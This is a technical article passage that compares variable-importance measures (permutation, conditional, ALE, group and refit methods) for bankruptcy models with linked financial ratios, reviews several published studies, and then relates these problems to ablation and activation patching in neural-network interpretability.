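Averaging can hide an interaction. If more debt raised the predicted risk of unprofitable firms and lowered that of profitable ones, the average curve could be flat. Zhu and Apley therefore also calculate a total score. They join the differences for individual firms into many separate curves, linking firms in neighbouring intervals that have similar values on the other ratios, and take the variance over all the curves. In their neural network for bicycle rentals, the working-day variable had a main score of 0.09 but a total score of 0.56, largely because rush-hour peaks occurred only on working days.

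They tested the measure on 10,000 simulated cases. The inputs x₂ and x₃ had a correlation of 0.9. The inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ had equally large separate effects, and x₁ and x₂ also interacted, so x₁ and x₂ should have about equal total scores, both higher than that of x₃. The fourth input had no effect. The table shows the square roots of the scores.

| Input | Network, permutation | Network, small steps | Forest, permutation | Forest, small steps |
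|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2.31 | 1.63 | 2.29 | 1.69 |
| x₂ | 2.32 | 1.63 | 1.87 | 1.65 |
| x₃ | 1.58 | 1.14 | 2.01 | 1.24 |
| x₄ | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Both measures ranked the predictors correctly for the network, but unrestricted permutation ranked x₃ above x₂ for the forest. The two models were equally accurate on ordinary data, but the forest was much less accurate outside it.

The small-step measure is also quick to compute, since it needs two predictions per case for each input. In Zhu and Apley's larger examples, it took up to three seconds per input, while 50 shuffles took ten seconds to a minute.

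Borgonovo and colleagues built two other ALE scores and tested them on the ten-input formula. One squares each small difference before adding them up, so the score shrinks as the intervals get narrower. For an input with a coefficient of 1 and a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, it is 0.005 with ten intervals and 0.00125 with twenty. The other averages the squared slopes, and it gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅ even at a correlation of 0.9. Whether this result is right depends on the definition of importance, so more data or better software cannot settle it. It is wrong by Borgonovo and colleagues' definition, because the correct score of x₁ has fallen to 0.033, but right by Zhu and Apley's, because the five coefficients are equal.

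Small steps do not help with exact identities either. Raising liabilities/assets from 0.60 to 0.64 while holding equity/assets at 0.40 creates an impossible firm, because the two ratios must sum to 1. For the earlier model with weights of 10 on equity and 9 on liabilities, the small-step scores are 4.00 for equity and 3.24 for liabilities. These are exactly half the permutation scores and are just as arbitrary.

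### Why exact duplicates score zero

Conditional and refitted scores have the opposite problem with duplicates. The table shows importance scores for the two-ratio example at different correlations, assuming both coefficients in the original model stay at 0.5.

| Correlation | Unrestricted, x₁ | Small steps, x₁ | Conditional, x₁ | Drop-and-refit, x₁ | Both shuffled as a block | Both dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
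| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 0.0475 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 1.99 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

When two predictors have a correlation of 1, as days outstanding and receivables/sales do, shuffling one conditional on the other changes nothing, and refitting the model without one loses no information. The regression method has no residuals to shuffle, and the only valid knockoff is the column itself. These results also hold for nonlinear models. The binned method can give a duplicate predictor a small positive score, but only because firms in the same bin differ slightly.

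It would be a mistake to delete every ratio that scores zero. Deleting either ratio alone leaves the error unchanged, but deleting both raises it by 1.0. Recalculating the scores after each deletion, as Gregorutti and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

### Shuffling ratios in groups

Group permutation, the block shuffle of the earlier examples, keeps the ratios in a block consistent, so equity and liabilities still sum to one. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) reports a test of group importance in models that add up separate curves, one per input. The outcome depended on only one of two inputs. The importance of the pair stayed constant as the correlation between the inputs varied, but the irrelevant input's share of it went from almost nothing when the two were uncorrelated to half when they were perfectly correlated.

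The accounting formulas are the best starting point for grouping financial ratios. Complements and reciprocals belong together, as do the cash conversion cycle and its three components. The analyst can then cluster the remaining ratios by rank correlation, which also catches curved relations. It is best to fix the groups before seeing any importance scores, since otherwise the analyst can make a favoured group look important by adding ratios to it.

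Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*, recommend using correlations conditional on the outcome, which in bankruptcy data means calculating them separately for failed firms and survivors. Two ratios can be correlated across all firms just because failing firms tend to do badly on both, and that does not make them substitutes. Zhou and colleagues then either cluster the inputs or score each input separately from those correlated with it, so that they cannot mask its importance.

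Some ratios belong to more than one group. EBIT/assets is a profitability ratio, but it equals EBIT/sales multiplied by sales/assets, which is a turnover ratio. If the analyst shuffles only the profitability ratios, the new EBIT/assets and EBIT/sales will usually conflict with the firm's old sales/assets. Adding sales/assets to the block may create a conflict with another turnover ratio, and the block can grow until it includes most of the data set. The analyst can avoid this by changing the underlying accounts and recalculating every ratio. Even when no identity links the shuffled ratios to the others, the combination can be implausible.

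A group score also provides little information about the individual members. The pair in the example scores 1.9 with coefficients of 0.5 and 0.5, and 2.0 with coefficients of 1 and 0, even though the second model ignores x₂. Larger groups tend to score higher because they contain more information, which favors a block of eight profitability ratios over a single measure of size.

Refitting can show what each member of a group contributes, but the answer depends on the order of removal. Wolock and colleagues define the importance of an input relative to any set of inputs that the analyst has already excluded. In the example, whichever of the two ratios, x₁ or x₂, is removed first scores 0.0475, and the other then scores 0.9025, for a total of 0.95.

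Debeer and Strobl give an example in which both figures would be useful. A company has developed two screening tests for a disease. If it can use only one test, it should choose the one that predicts best alone. If doctors already use another test, it should choose the one that adds most to that test. Similarly, a lender's choice of financial ratios depends on which ratios it already collects.

The table matches each measure to the question it answers.

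| Measure | Question it answers | Extra work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted permutation | How much does this model's error rise if the ratio takes values from any firm? | None | Depends on predictions for impossible firms |
| Conditional permutation, including residual and knockoff methods | How much does this model rely on information in the ratio that the other ratios lack? | A grid or a model of how the ratios are related | Gives exact duplicates zero |
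| Drop-and-refit or permute-and-refit | How much worse could a new model predict without the ratio? | At least one new model per ratio | Gives exact duplicates zero and does not describe the original model |
| Small steps (ALE) | How strongly do this model's predictions respond to the ratio near real firms? | None | Arbitrary for exact duplicates and ignores whether predictions are right |
| Group permutation | How much does this model rely on a set of related ratios? | A choice of groups | Cannot separate the members |
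| Group drop-and-refit | How much worse could a new model predict without the whole set? | One new model per group | Cannot separate the members |
| Refitting after removing a ratio's correlates | How useful would the ratio be without its substitutes? | Two new models per ratio | Gives high scores to ratios that merely stand in for others |

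## What published bankruptcy rankings show

Published rankings of financial ratios are hard to check because nobody knows how much each ratio contributed to the failure of real firms. Critics can usually show only that a ranking may be wrong. They can prove an error only in special cases, such as when two ratios carry identical information and a study selects one but not the other.

### Changing one ratio or the whole set of accounts

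Teodorescu and Toader (2026), in *From Variable Importance to Economic Scenarios*, trained XGBoost models on 360,249 observations of Romanian companies. They counted a firm as failed when its equity went from positive to negative. The predictors were firm size, industry, 44 financial ratios, and items from the financial statements divided by total assets. Permutation importance was unstable, which they attribute to redundancy and compensation among the predictors.

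Many of the ratios are certainly redundant, because they can be calculated from the scaled items. If receivables are 0.30 of assets and sales are 1.20 times assets, receivables/sales must be 0.25. A tree needs many splits to approximate this division, so the ratio may still help the model, but it adds no information. Redundancy may also have caused the instability, but this is harder to prove because random variation in training can also reorder ratios with similar scores. The explanation fits the breast tumour models of Caraker and colleagues, where closely correlated measurements often swapped ranks from one seed to the next.

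Changing a single variable had little effect on the predicted probability of failure, and coherent changes to the financial statements had a substantially larger one. An invented example shows why. A firm has assets of 100, liabilities of 80 and annual sales of 120. A large customer collapses, and the firm writes off 15 of the 35 its customers owe. Ignoring tax, the loss reduces assets, equity and EBIT by 15 each.

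| Ratio | Before | After the write-off |
|---|---|---|
| Equity / assets | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Liabilities / assets | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Current assets / current liabilities | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| EBIT / assets | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| EBIT / sales | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Sales / assets | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Days outstanding | 106 | 61 |

If an analyst lowers only equity/assets to 0.06, the model still receives six ratios from a healthier firm. Sales/assets and days outstanding, in the last two rows, both appear to improve after the write-off, so an analyst who worsened every ratio separately would describe a different firm.

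A scenario's larger effect does not prove that the permutation ranking was wrong, because a scenario changes many inputs at once and would usually move the prediction further even if every score were correct. The definition of failure also matters. This firm's equity has fallen from 20 to 5, so a further loss of just over 5 would count as failure. Scenarios are more useful to a manager because they describe events that can happen, but the result is still only the model's prediction for such a firm.

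Importance may be more stable for groups of variables than for individual ones. *Regional Heterogeneity and Firm Failure Prediction* used about 360,000 Romanian observations, with ratios from 2021 and failures from 2022. It compared permutation importance by class of variable and found similar patterns across regions. Adding broad regions improved the predictions, but adding counties did not improve them further. The study suggests that other predictors already contain part of the regional information. If so, a location variable can add little to a model even when failure rates differ between places.

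### Why location came first in central Europe

Tomczak and Denisiuk (2026) found the opposite for location in *Selection of over time stability ratios using machine learning techniques*. They calculated 78 indicators for 145,638 company-years from the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia between 2018 and 2021. In the pooled data, the state where a firm was registered was the only indicator that all four of their importance methods selected. Legal form and date of incorporation were each selected by three methods.

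Equity/assets is missing from the pooled list and from the list for every country. This is surprising because Tomczak and Denisiuk defined failure as negative equity and included equity/assets among their 78 indicators. They mention no time lag between the indicators and the outcome. If both came from the same accounts, a single split at zero on equity/assets, equity/liabilities or equity/fixed assets would identify every failure, as would a split at one on liabilities/assets.

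Compensation could explain a low permutation score, since the forest has several perfect substitutes for equity/assets. But Tomczak and Denisiuk also used the mean decrease in Gini impurity, which involves no shuffling and adds up how much each indicator's splits separate failed firms from survivors during training. In a rough calculation from their published counts, separating Slovak firms from the rest removes about 4% of the Gini impurity in the pooled data, while a split on negative equity removes all of it. Even if several equity ratios shared that reduction, each should score far above state of registration.

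Compensation alone therefore cannot explain why equity/assets is missing. The indicators may have come from earlier accounts than the outcome, but equity/assets should be a strong predictor even with a one-year lag. Some step in the analysis may also have kept the forest from using equity directly.

The high rank of location is easier to explain, because recorded failure rates differ enormously between the four countries.

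| Country | Company-years | Failures | Failure rate | Failures in 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 9,779 | 68 | 0.7% | 0 |
| Hungary | 61,306 | 417 | 0.7% | 19 |
| Poland | 50,750 | 1,720 | 3.4% | 366 |
| Slovakia | 23,803 | 2,847 | 12.0% | 1,374 |
| All four | 145,638 | 5,052 | 3.5% | 1,759 |

Ranking firms only by these failure rates for their countries would give an AUROC of 0.78. State of registration identifies the country, so it is a good predictor in this data set. It does not appear on the list for any single country, which suggests that its value came mainly from differences between countries.

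Those differences may have little to do with the risk of doing business in each place. Hungarian failures fell from 289 in 2018 to 4 in 2021, although the number of firms hardly changed. Pandemic support may have helped, but such a large fall could also reflect which accounts were available, especially since Tomczak and Denisiuk removed every record with missing information. This doubt applies less to legal form and date of incorporation, which all four methods also selected within Slovakia.

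### Duplicate ratios and the stability rule

Tomczak and Denisiuk called an indicator stable if it ranked in the top ten in each of 2018–19, 2020–21 and the full period. They then counted how many of the four methods selected it. This rule favours consistency over high rank, so an indicator that ranked tenth all three times would pass, while one that ranked second, eleventh and second would fail.

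Their list of indicators contains several exact or nearly exact duplicates:

| Indicators | Relation | Selection within countries |
|---|---|---|
| Liabilities/assets, equity/assets and equity/liabilities | Each determines the other two | Only equity/liabilities, in Poland and Slovakia |
| Inventory days and inventory turnover | Reciprocals, apart from the factor 365 | Both or neither |
| Receivables days and receivables turnover | Reciprocals, apart from the factor 365 | Both or neither |
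| Current-liability days and current-liability turnover | Reciprocals, apart from the factor 365 | Both or neither |
| Log of assets and log of assets/GDP | Differ by a constant within a country and year | Both or neither |

The first row is a demonstrable misattribution if we read the lists as facts about firms. If liabilities include everything a firm owes, the three ratios rank firms in the same order or exactly the reverse. A firm with equity/assets of 0.20 must have liabilities/assets of 0.80 and equity/liabilities of 0.25. Trees can use the three interchangeably, so there is no basis for concluding that equity matters relative to liabilities but not relative to assets. Small differences in the ratios' scores probably put them on different sides of the top-ten cut-off.

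For the Czech Republic, the ten indicators selected by mean decrease in accuracy included the three reciprocal pairs. Three quantities therefore took six of the ten places and may have displaced ratios with information of their own.

The Czech results have a more basic problem, which is that the sample for 2020 and 2021 contained no failures, so the rankings for those years could not reflect differences between failed firms and survivors. Yet each method selected exactly ten indicators, so by the stability rule its top ten must have contained the same indicators in all three periods. The data from the pandemic period therefore do not support the conclusion that prompt collection of receivables is crucial for Czech firms.

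The Hungarian ranking for 2020–21 is also fragile, because it is based on 19 failures and 78 indicators. Only four indicators passed the stability rule, and each was selected by a single method. In the pooled data, 78% of the failures in 2020–21 were Slovak, compared with 45% in 2018–19. A ranking can change between the periods because the mix of countries changed, even if each ratio predicts failure as well as before.

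Agreement between the four methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them describe random forests trained on the same data. One method ranks indicators by the standard error of their permutation importance. In the R package that Tomczak and Denisiuk used, this standard error measures how uncertain an importance score is, so an indicator can rank high because its score varies a lot between trees.

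### Two measures of the same cash

The Bank of Italy had much more data on each firm's borrowing. Cascarino, Moscatelli and Parlapiano (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trained a random forest and a logit model on 327,410 Italian firms and tested them on 330,093 observations from the following year. They counted a firm as in default if more than 5% of its credit was non-performing for at least three months of the year. The inputs included accounting ratios and figures from the national credit register, such as the share of available credit a firm had drawn.

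Cascarino and colleagues ranked the inputs by how much an unrestricted shuffle lowered AUROC. Both models relied heavily on drawn credit, but the forest made more use of accounting ratios, including cash/short-term debt and cash/total assets. To plot each input's effect, they chose ALE plots over a method that ignores correlation, because many of their ratios share quantities such as cash, but they did not take the same precaution in the ranking.

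The published figures show how often the shuffle creates impossible firms. One example firm has cash/total assets of 0.14, cash/short-term debt of 0.39 and equity/assets of 0.57. Its short-term debt is about 36% of its assets, which fits within total liabilities of 43%. If a shuffle replaces the 0.39 with the median value of 0.11, short-term debt becomes 127% of assets. Any replacement below about 0.33 makes short-term debt larger than total liabilities, so more than half of the firms in the test data have values that would be impossible for this firm.

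This proves that the importance score for cash/short-term debt depends partly on impossible firms. It doesn't prove that the score is too high, because cash/total assets could have compensated for the shuffled ratio and lowered the score.

Shapley values for the same forest show that interpreting the two cash ratios separately can be misleading. The table gives the ratios' contributions to the predicted default probability of three firms, in percentage points.

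| Predicted default probability | Cash / short-term debt | Cash / total assets | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | −0.72 | +0.27 | −0.45 |
| 1.5% | −0.41 | +0.08 | −0.33 |
| 5% | +0.33 | −0.08 | +0.25 |

The contributions of the two ratios have opposite signs for every firm. Taken alone, the last firm's low cash relative to assets seems to make it safer. One possible explanation is that cash/total assets partly measures debt. If cash/short-term debt stays fixed, a rise in cash/total assets means that short-term debt has also risen relative to assets. The sums of the two contributions are easier to interpret, because they lower the predicted risk for the two firms with more cash and raise it for the firm with little cash.

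Cascarino and colleagues also measured how much each shuffle changed the predictions, whether or not accuracy fell. Past non-performing loans ranked fifth by AUROC but barely changed the average prediction, since only about 1% of firms had them. Value added/total assets showed the reverse pattern, which Cascarino and colleagues treated as a possible sign of overfitting. Another possible cause is that shuffling created impossible firms. Value added normally includes both wages and earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA), so it should not be smaller than EBITDA. In the second example firm, EBITDA is about 10.4% of assets, and roughly a quarter of the available replacement values for value added are lower than that.

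They argue that a forest could help lenders assess firms with little credit history, because it makes more use of accounting data. The ranking supports this only indirectly, since it describes a forest that was trained with the credit-register variables. A direct test would retrain both models without those variables and compare their accuracy on firms with short credit histories.

Changes in rankings over time also need careful interpretation. Cascarino and colleagues found that liquidity ratios became more important in 2012–13, when defaults peaked. Moscatelli (2022) reported in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides on the same project, that balance-sheet indicators as a whole were more important outside crises. The slides used a slightly different definition of default and earlier test data, which may explain the discrepancy. A ratio's importance score could also change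 from year to year because its correlations with other ratios changed, even if it predicted default equally well on its own.

### Statistical corrections and agreement with theory

Some researchers try to correct the importance scores. In *Financial distress prediction using a corrected feature selection measure* (2022), Qian, Wang and colleagues applied PIMP to data on 4,167 listed Chinese companies from 2001 to 2019. They report that PIMP corrected bias in the scores and that removing redundant features improved most of their models.

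PIMP does not solve the problem of correlated ratios, because two duplicate ratios can both pass its test. It can remove ratios that contribute only noise, which may be why prediction improved. That improvement supports using PIMP as a filter, but it is not evidence that the remaining ratios have the right importance scores.

Other researchers check whether a ranking makes economic sense. In *Bankruptcy Prediction via Hybrid Resampling and Stacking Ensemble Techniques*, Ampomah, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) studied 6,819 Taiwanese observations, 220 of them bankruptcies. They used five selection algorithms to reduce 95 predictors to 23, then calculated Shapley values for a boosted model and a neural network. The most important predictors measured profitability, debt and efficiency, which agrees with bankruptcy theory and earlier studies. They concluded that this agreement increases confidence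 that the models captured plausible economic signals rather than statistical artefacts.

The agreement supports the conclusion that models can predict bankruptcy from debt and profitability, but it cannot show which debt ratio matters. The 23 predictors include net worth/assets and the debt ratio, which sum to one, and equity/liabilities, which can be calculated from either. In the boosted model, net worth/assets ranked third and the debt ratio fourth. In the neural network, the debt ratio ranked first and net worth/assets was not in the top five. Theory gives no reason to prefer either ranking, because both ratios contain the same information.

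The check is also too easy to pass. Almost all of the 23 predictors measure profitability, debt, liquidity or efficiency, so nearly any order would have looked sensible. Earlier studies used similar ratios linked by the same accounting identities, so their rankings could share the same errors. A stronger test would be to add an artificial duplicate of a leading ratio, retrain the models and see whether the ranking changes, as Basu and Maji did with house prices.

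The boosted model's training data raise another problem. To balance the two classes, Ampomah and colleagues used a method that creates artificial bankrupt firms, which made up more than 95% of the bankrupt cases in the balanced training set. Such methods typically place a new case between two similar real ones, which preserves sums but not ratios. For example, a new firm halfway between firms with equity/assets of 0.1 and 0.5 has equity/assets of 0.3 and liabilities/assets of 0.7, which correctly add up to 1. Its equity/liabilities ratio should be 0.43, but the midpoint of the original values is 0.56. The error is smaller when the two firms are more alike. A model trained this way has already learned partly from firms that could not exist before any ratio is shuffled to measure its importance.

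### From a ranking to a stress test

A ranking matters more when someone uses it to decide what to change. Nocciola and Scaglioni built a stress test in *Learning probability of default and stress testing*, a 2026 European Central Bank working paper. A stress test estimates how many borrowers would default in a recession and how this would affect banks. Using a sample of 10,000 European non-financial firms, they trained a random forest to predict default and used the importance ranking to choose which items in the firms' accounts to shock.

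The ranking uses mean absolute Shapley values, not permutation importance. Financial expenses came first, followed by total cash, cash and equivalents, and cash flow. The main text does not specify whether the Shapley values are conditional or marginal, which differ in how they treat correlated inputs. The two cash measures overlap heavily, as do total debt, total liabilities and loans, which also rank in the top ten. The individual positions of these measures may therefore be unreliable with either type of Shapley value.

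The top positions also reflect the definition of default. Nocciola and Scaglioni count a firm as defaulting when its cash and cash inflows in a quarter do not cover its financial expenses. They used inputs from earlier quarters to avoid a mechanical link with the outcome. But they built the quarterly data from annual accounts, carrying the latest accounts forward when a firm had no quarterly ones. For such firms, consecutive quarters can contain identical figures, so the lagged inputs may include the numbers that define default.

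The shocks reach the firms' accounts in four steps:

1. The scenario gives the growth g of output in each country and sector. The logarithm of each main item x changes by βₓg, where βₓ is the item's historical sensitivity to output. The main items are total assets, debt, operating profit, cash flow and sales.
2. The procedure rebuilds most of the remaining balance sheet from each firm's past proportions. If current assets were typically 60% of total assets, they stay at 60%. Cash also changes with the projected cash flow.
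3. Interest rates rise as output falls, with an extra 0.25 percentage points in the baseline scenario and 0.64 in the adverse one. Multiplying the annual rate by debt and dividing by four gives quarterly financial expenses.
4. The forest predicts default from the new accounts.

For a firm with debt of 100 and an interest rate of 4%, the extra 0.64 points alone would raise quarterly financial expenses from 1.00 to 1.16.

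Rebuilding the accounts moves related items together, including those with low scores, which limits the effect of a wrong ranking. If the test lowered total cash but left cash and equivalents unchanged, the forest could still score the firm as if it had plenty of cash, and the predicted default rate would probably be too low. The five main items are also not simply the highest-ranked ones, so an error in the order of two cash measures should matter much less than in a test that shocked only the highest-ranked inputs.

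However, consistent accounts are not always realistic. Suppose a firm has assets of 100 and liabilities of 80, and its assets fall by 10%. If liabilities stay at 80% of assets, they fall to 72, leaving equity of 18. A real firm that lost 10 through bad debts would still owe 80 and have equity of 10. The test keeps the ratio of liabilities to assets fixed when assets fall, so it may understate the risk for heavily indebted firms.

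In the first year of the adverse scenario, the forest's predicted default rate roughly doubled to about 7%, rising much more than the logit model's rate. When Nocciola and Scaglioni weighted the predictions by the size of banks' loans, the forest's risk index for the banking sector rose from 5.5% to more than 8.5%. These results depend on how the forest responds to the shocked accounts as well as on which items the ranking selected.

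Higher interest rates had a stronger effect than lower output. Nocciola and Scaglioni suggest this is because rates directly affect financial expenses, the most important input. But financial expenses are also part of the definition of default, so the ranking and the stress result are not independent evidence.

The predicted default rate also jumped at one point although interest rates had hardly changed. Nocciola and Scaglioni interpret this as strong nonlinearity that could inform monetary policy. The jump may reflect a real threshold, but it could also arise because a forest predicts in steps, and adding the same amount to every firm's interest rate can push many firms across a split at once. Supervisors could test for a real threshold by retraining the forest on new samples and checking whether the jump stays at the same interest rate.

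## From shuffled ratios to ablated neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks also replace part of the input, such as an image patch or a word, or one of the network's internal values, and measure how much the output changes. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for scoring inputs and methods for scoring a network's internal parts use the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score. The problems with shuffled ratios could therefore affect both.

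### The parts of a network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes numbers from earlier layers and calculates new ones, called activations. The smallest unit is a neuron, which typically multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero.

Most language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small square patches in an image. It keeps a list of numbers for each token. Attention heads move information between tokens, and feed-forward modules process each token separately.

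Researchers can ablate pixels or words, single neurons, attention heads, feed-forward modules or whole layers. They can also ablate a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons. This is useful because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, as Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) explain in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. If two neurons have activations of 3 and 1, and a direction has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the activation along that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Ablating the direction means subtracting 2.6 times the weights from the two activations, which leaves 1.44 and −1.08 and reduces the activation along the direction to zero.

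### Four kinds of ablation

In this invented network, the output is a score that depends on two neurons, a and b:

score = b + max(0, a − 2)

Neuron a therefore affects the score only when its activation is above 2. The table shows the activations for four inputs, then the result of shuffling a's column.

| Input | Neuron a | Neuron b | Score | Shuffled a | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
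| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

Resample ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. Doing this for every row in a table of activations amounts to unrestricted permutation of that neuron's column. It creates the same kind of mismatch. Input 1 now has the highest value of a and the lowest value of b, although a never falls as b rises in the original data.

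The other common methods replace the activation with a constant. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation, and optimal ablation uses the constant that reduces the model's performance least.

| Method | Replacement for a | Average squared change in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 10 |
| Mean ablation | 3 | 7 |
| Resample ablation | a's value on a random input | 12, averaged over all orderings |
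| Optimal ablation | 4 | 6 |

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, introduced the last method. If M(X) is the network's normal output and Mₐ(X) its output with the component fixed at a, the optimal constant is the value of a that minimises

E[ L(Mₐ(X), M(X)) ]

The loss L compares the altered output with the network's own normal output, whereas Breiman's procedure compares predictions with true outcomes. So with squared error, resample ablation gives twice the squared-change score discussed earlier.

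Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the rest of the network needs. Spoofing inserts false information, so the network treats the input as a different one or receives a contradictory mixture. All four methods delete everything that *a* carries about the particular input. The lowest possible loss is 6, so Li and Janson would attribute the other 6 in the resample score to spoofing. They acknowledge that even the best constant may cause some spoofing. The definition doesn't require that constant to be a value the component ever produces.

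For real networks, researchers have to search for the best constant. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a network responsible for a task, starts from the mean and adjusts it in up to 1,000 small steps.

A component's measured importance depends heavily on the ablation method. Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, an early language model, on sentences that begin like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right next word is "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward module, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of that from zero ablation, 33% of that from mean ablation and 18% of that from resample ablation. By their definitions, more than 80% of the typical component's resample score came from spoofing.

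### Activation patching

Resample ablation takes its replacement from a random run of the network, while activation patching takes it from a run the researcher has chosen. Some authors use "activation patching" for every kind of ablation, but the procedure in the narrower sense has four steps:

1. Run the network on a clean input, which produces the behaviour of interest, and save the activations.
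2. Run it on a corrupted input, which is the clean input with the relevant detail changed, and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted input again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the two outputs the replacement restores.

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, calculate the restored share as

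(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In the small network, input 4 can serve as the clean input and input 1 as the corrupted one. Copying neuron a's activation of 8 from the clean run into the corrupted run raises the score from 1 to 7. This restores (7 − 1)/(10 − 1), or 67%, of the difference between the two scores, and neuron b accounts for the rest. Wong and colleagues used the method to study how language models answer multiple-choice questions. In their corrupted questions, the correct option had a different letter or different text. They also copied the activation along a single direction and left the rest of the corrupted run unchanged.

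Cirillo and colleagues tested a sound-recognition transformer that correctly classified one recording as rain and another as a vacuum cleaner. When they copied the output of the first feed-forward module from the vacuum-cleaner run into the rain run, the network's raw score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the prediction changed. Patching the second or third module also changed the prediction, but patching any later one did not. This is good evidence that each of the first three modules can switch the prediction for this pair of recordings, but it does not show that the later modules do nothing.

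Patching every component requires a new run for each, so researchers often use a quicker approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the slope of the output with respect to the activation. This can be badly wrong when the slope changes. In the small network, a has no effect on the score near 0, so the slope at input 1 is zero and attribution patching predicts no change. The real change is 6.

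### The argument, premise by premise

The argument that the problems of bankruptcy models carry over to AI has five premises:

1. Researchers replace one part of a system and leave the other parts as they were.
2. The parts are statistically dependent.
3. The replacement therefore creates a combination that does not occur naturally, or leaves a substitute that supplies the same information, or both.
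4. Training has not determined how the model should respond to unnatural combinations.
5. Researchers use the result to draw conclusions about how the model works on ordinary inputs.

If all five premises are true, the measured effect can be a poor guide to the part's role in normal operation. Premise 4 is needed only for unnatural combinations, since a substitute can hide a part's importance even if the model responds sensibly to every altered input.

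| Premise | Tree ensembles on tables | Inputs to neural networks | Internal activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One part replaced | Yes, unless the analyst shuffles groups | Often many pixels or words at once | Usually, though researchers also ablate groups |
| 2. Dependence | Yes, and exact for some ratios | Yes, especially between neighbouring pixels | Yes, because all activations come from the same input |
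| 3. Unnatural combinations or substitutes | Both | Both | Both can occur, depending on the component and the replacement |
| 4. Response not fixed by training | Yes, because leaves extend into regions without data | Yes, unless training included inputs with missing parts | Mostly, although some networks train with random activations set to zero |
| 5. Conclusion about normal operation | Depends on the analyst's question | Usually | Usually |

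*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) illustrates premise 4 with a classifier trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To explain a prediction, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token that never appeared in the training data. The classifier's output for that token therefore depends largely on the network's starting weights and training settings. Every importance score is the difference between the output for a word and this arbitrary output.

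They reject a more common version of the argument, that with unfamiliar inputs we cannot tell whether missing information or the strangeness of the input caused the drop. They reply that there is no ambiguity for a fixed model, because replacing the word caused the change in output. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but it may partly reflect a random seed. The dispute over unrestricted permutation is similar, since the score correctly describes the function but may not answer the question people are asking.

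Premise 5 is therefore the one to check first. The argument applies to someone who reads the result of ablating an attention head as a description of what the head normally does, but not to an engineer who plans to delete the head to make the network smaller. The engineer needs to know what happens when the head is gone, however unnatural the resulting activations are.

### How activations differ from ratios

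Shuffling one ratio leaves the other ratios unchanged, but ablating a neuron changes everything that later layers compute from it. Later components may reduce the damage, and researchers have found attention heads in language models that do this. An ablation score therefore reflects both the loss of the component and how the rest of the network responds.

Researchers also have more control over the replacement than a bankruptcy analyst does. A researcher can write the same sentence with a different name, but an analyst can't find a second firm that differs from the first only in its receivables. In the GPT-2 test, Li and Janson also took replacement activations from sentences that differed only in the names. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 89% of the loss from these matched replacements and 18% of the loss from random ones. A matched input thus seems to avoid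 much of the spoofing. However, it also keeps whatever the two sentences share, so the test measures only the role of the detail that changed.

Finally, researchers can inspect what happens after the replacement, layer by layer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) compared pairs of images that differed only in one visual cue, such as the background behind a bird. At each layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue, and calculated how much of the cue's effect on the prediction this removed. The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers but often little in later ones, because information about the cue had spread to other locations. Someone who ablated only the original location in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the cue did not matter.

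### Why blanked pixels mislead a classifier

The oldest way to test the parts of an image is to cover them. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey patch across an image and plotted the probability of the correct class at each position. A simpler version sets one input at a time to zero. If S(x) is the score for the class of interest, the importance of input i is

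S(x) − S(x with xᵢ = 0)

Neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so covering a small patch may change the network's output little, and the result depends strongly on how many pixels the researcher covers at once. Covering more makes the image less natural.

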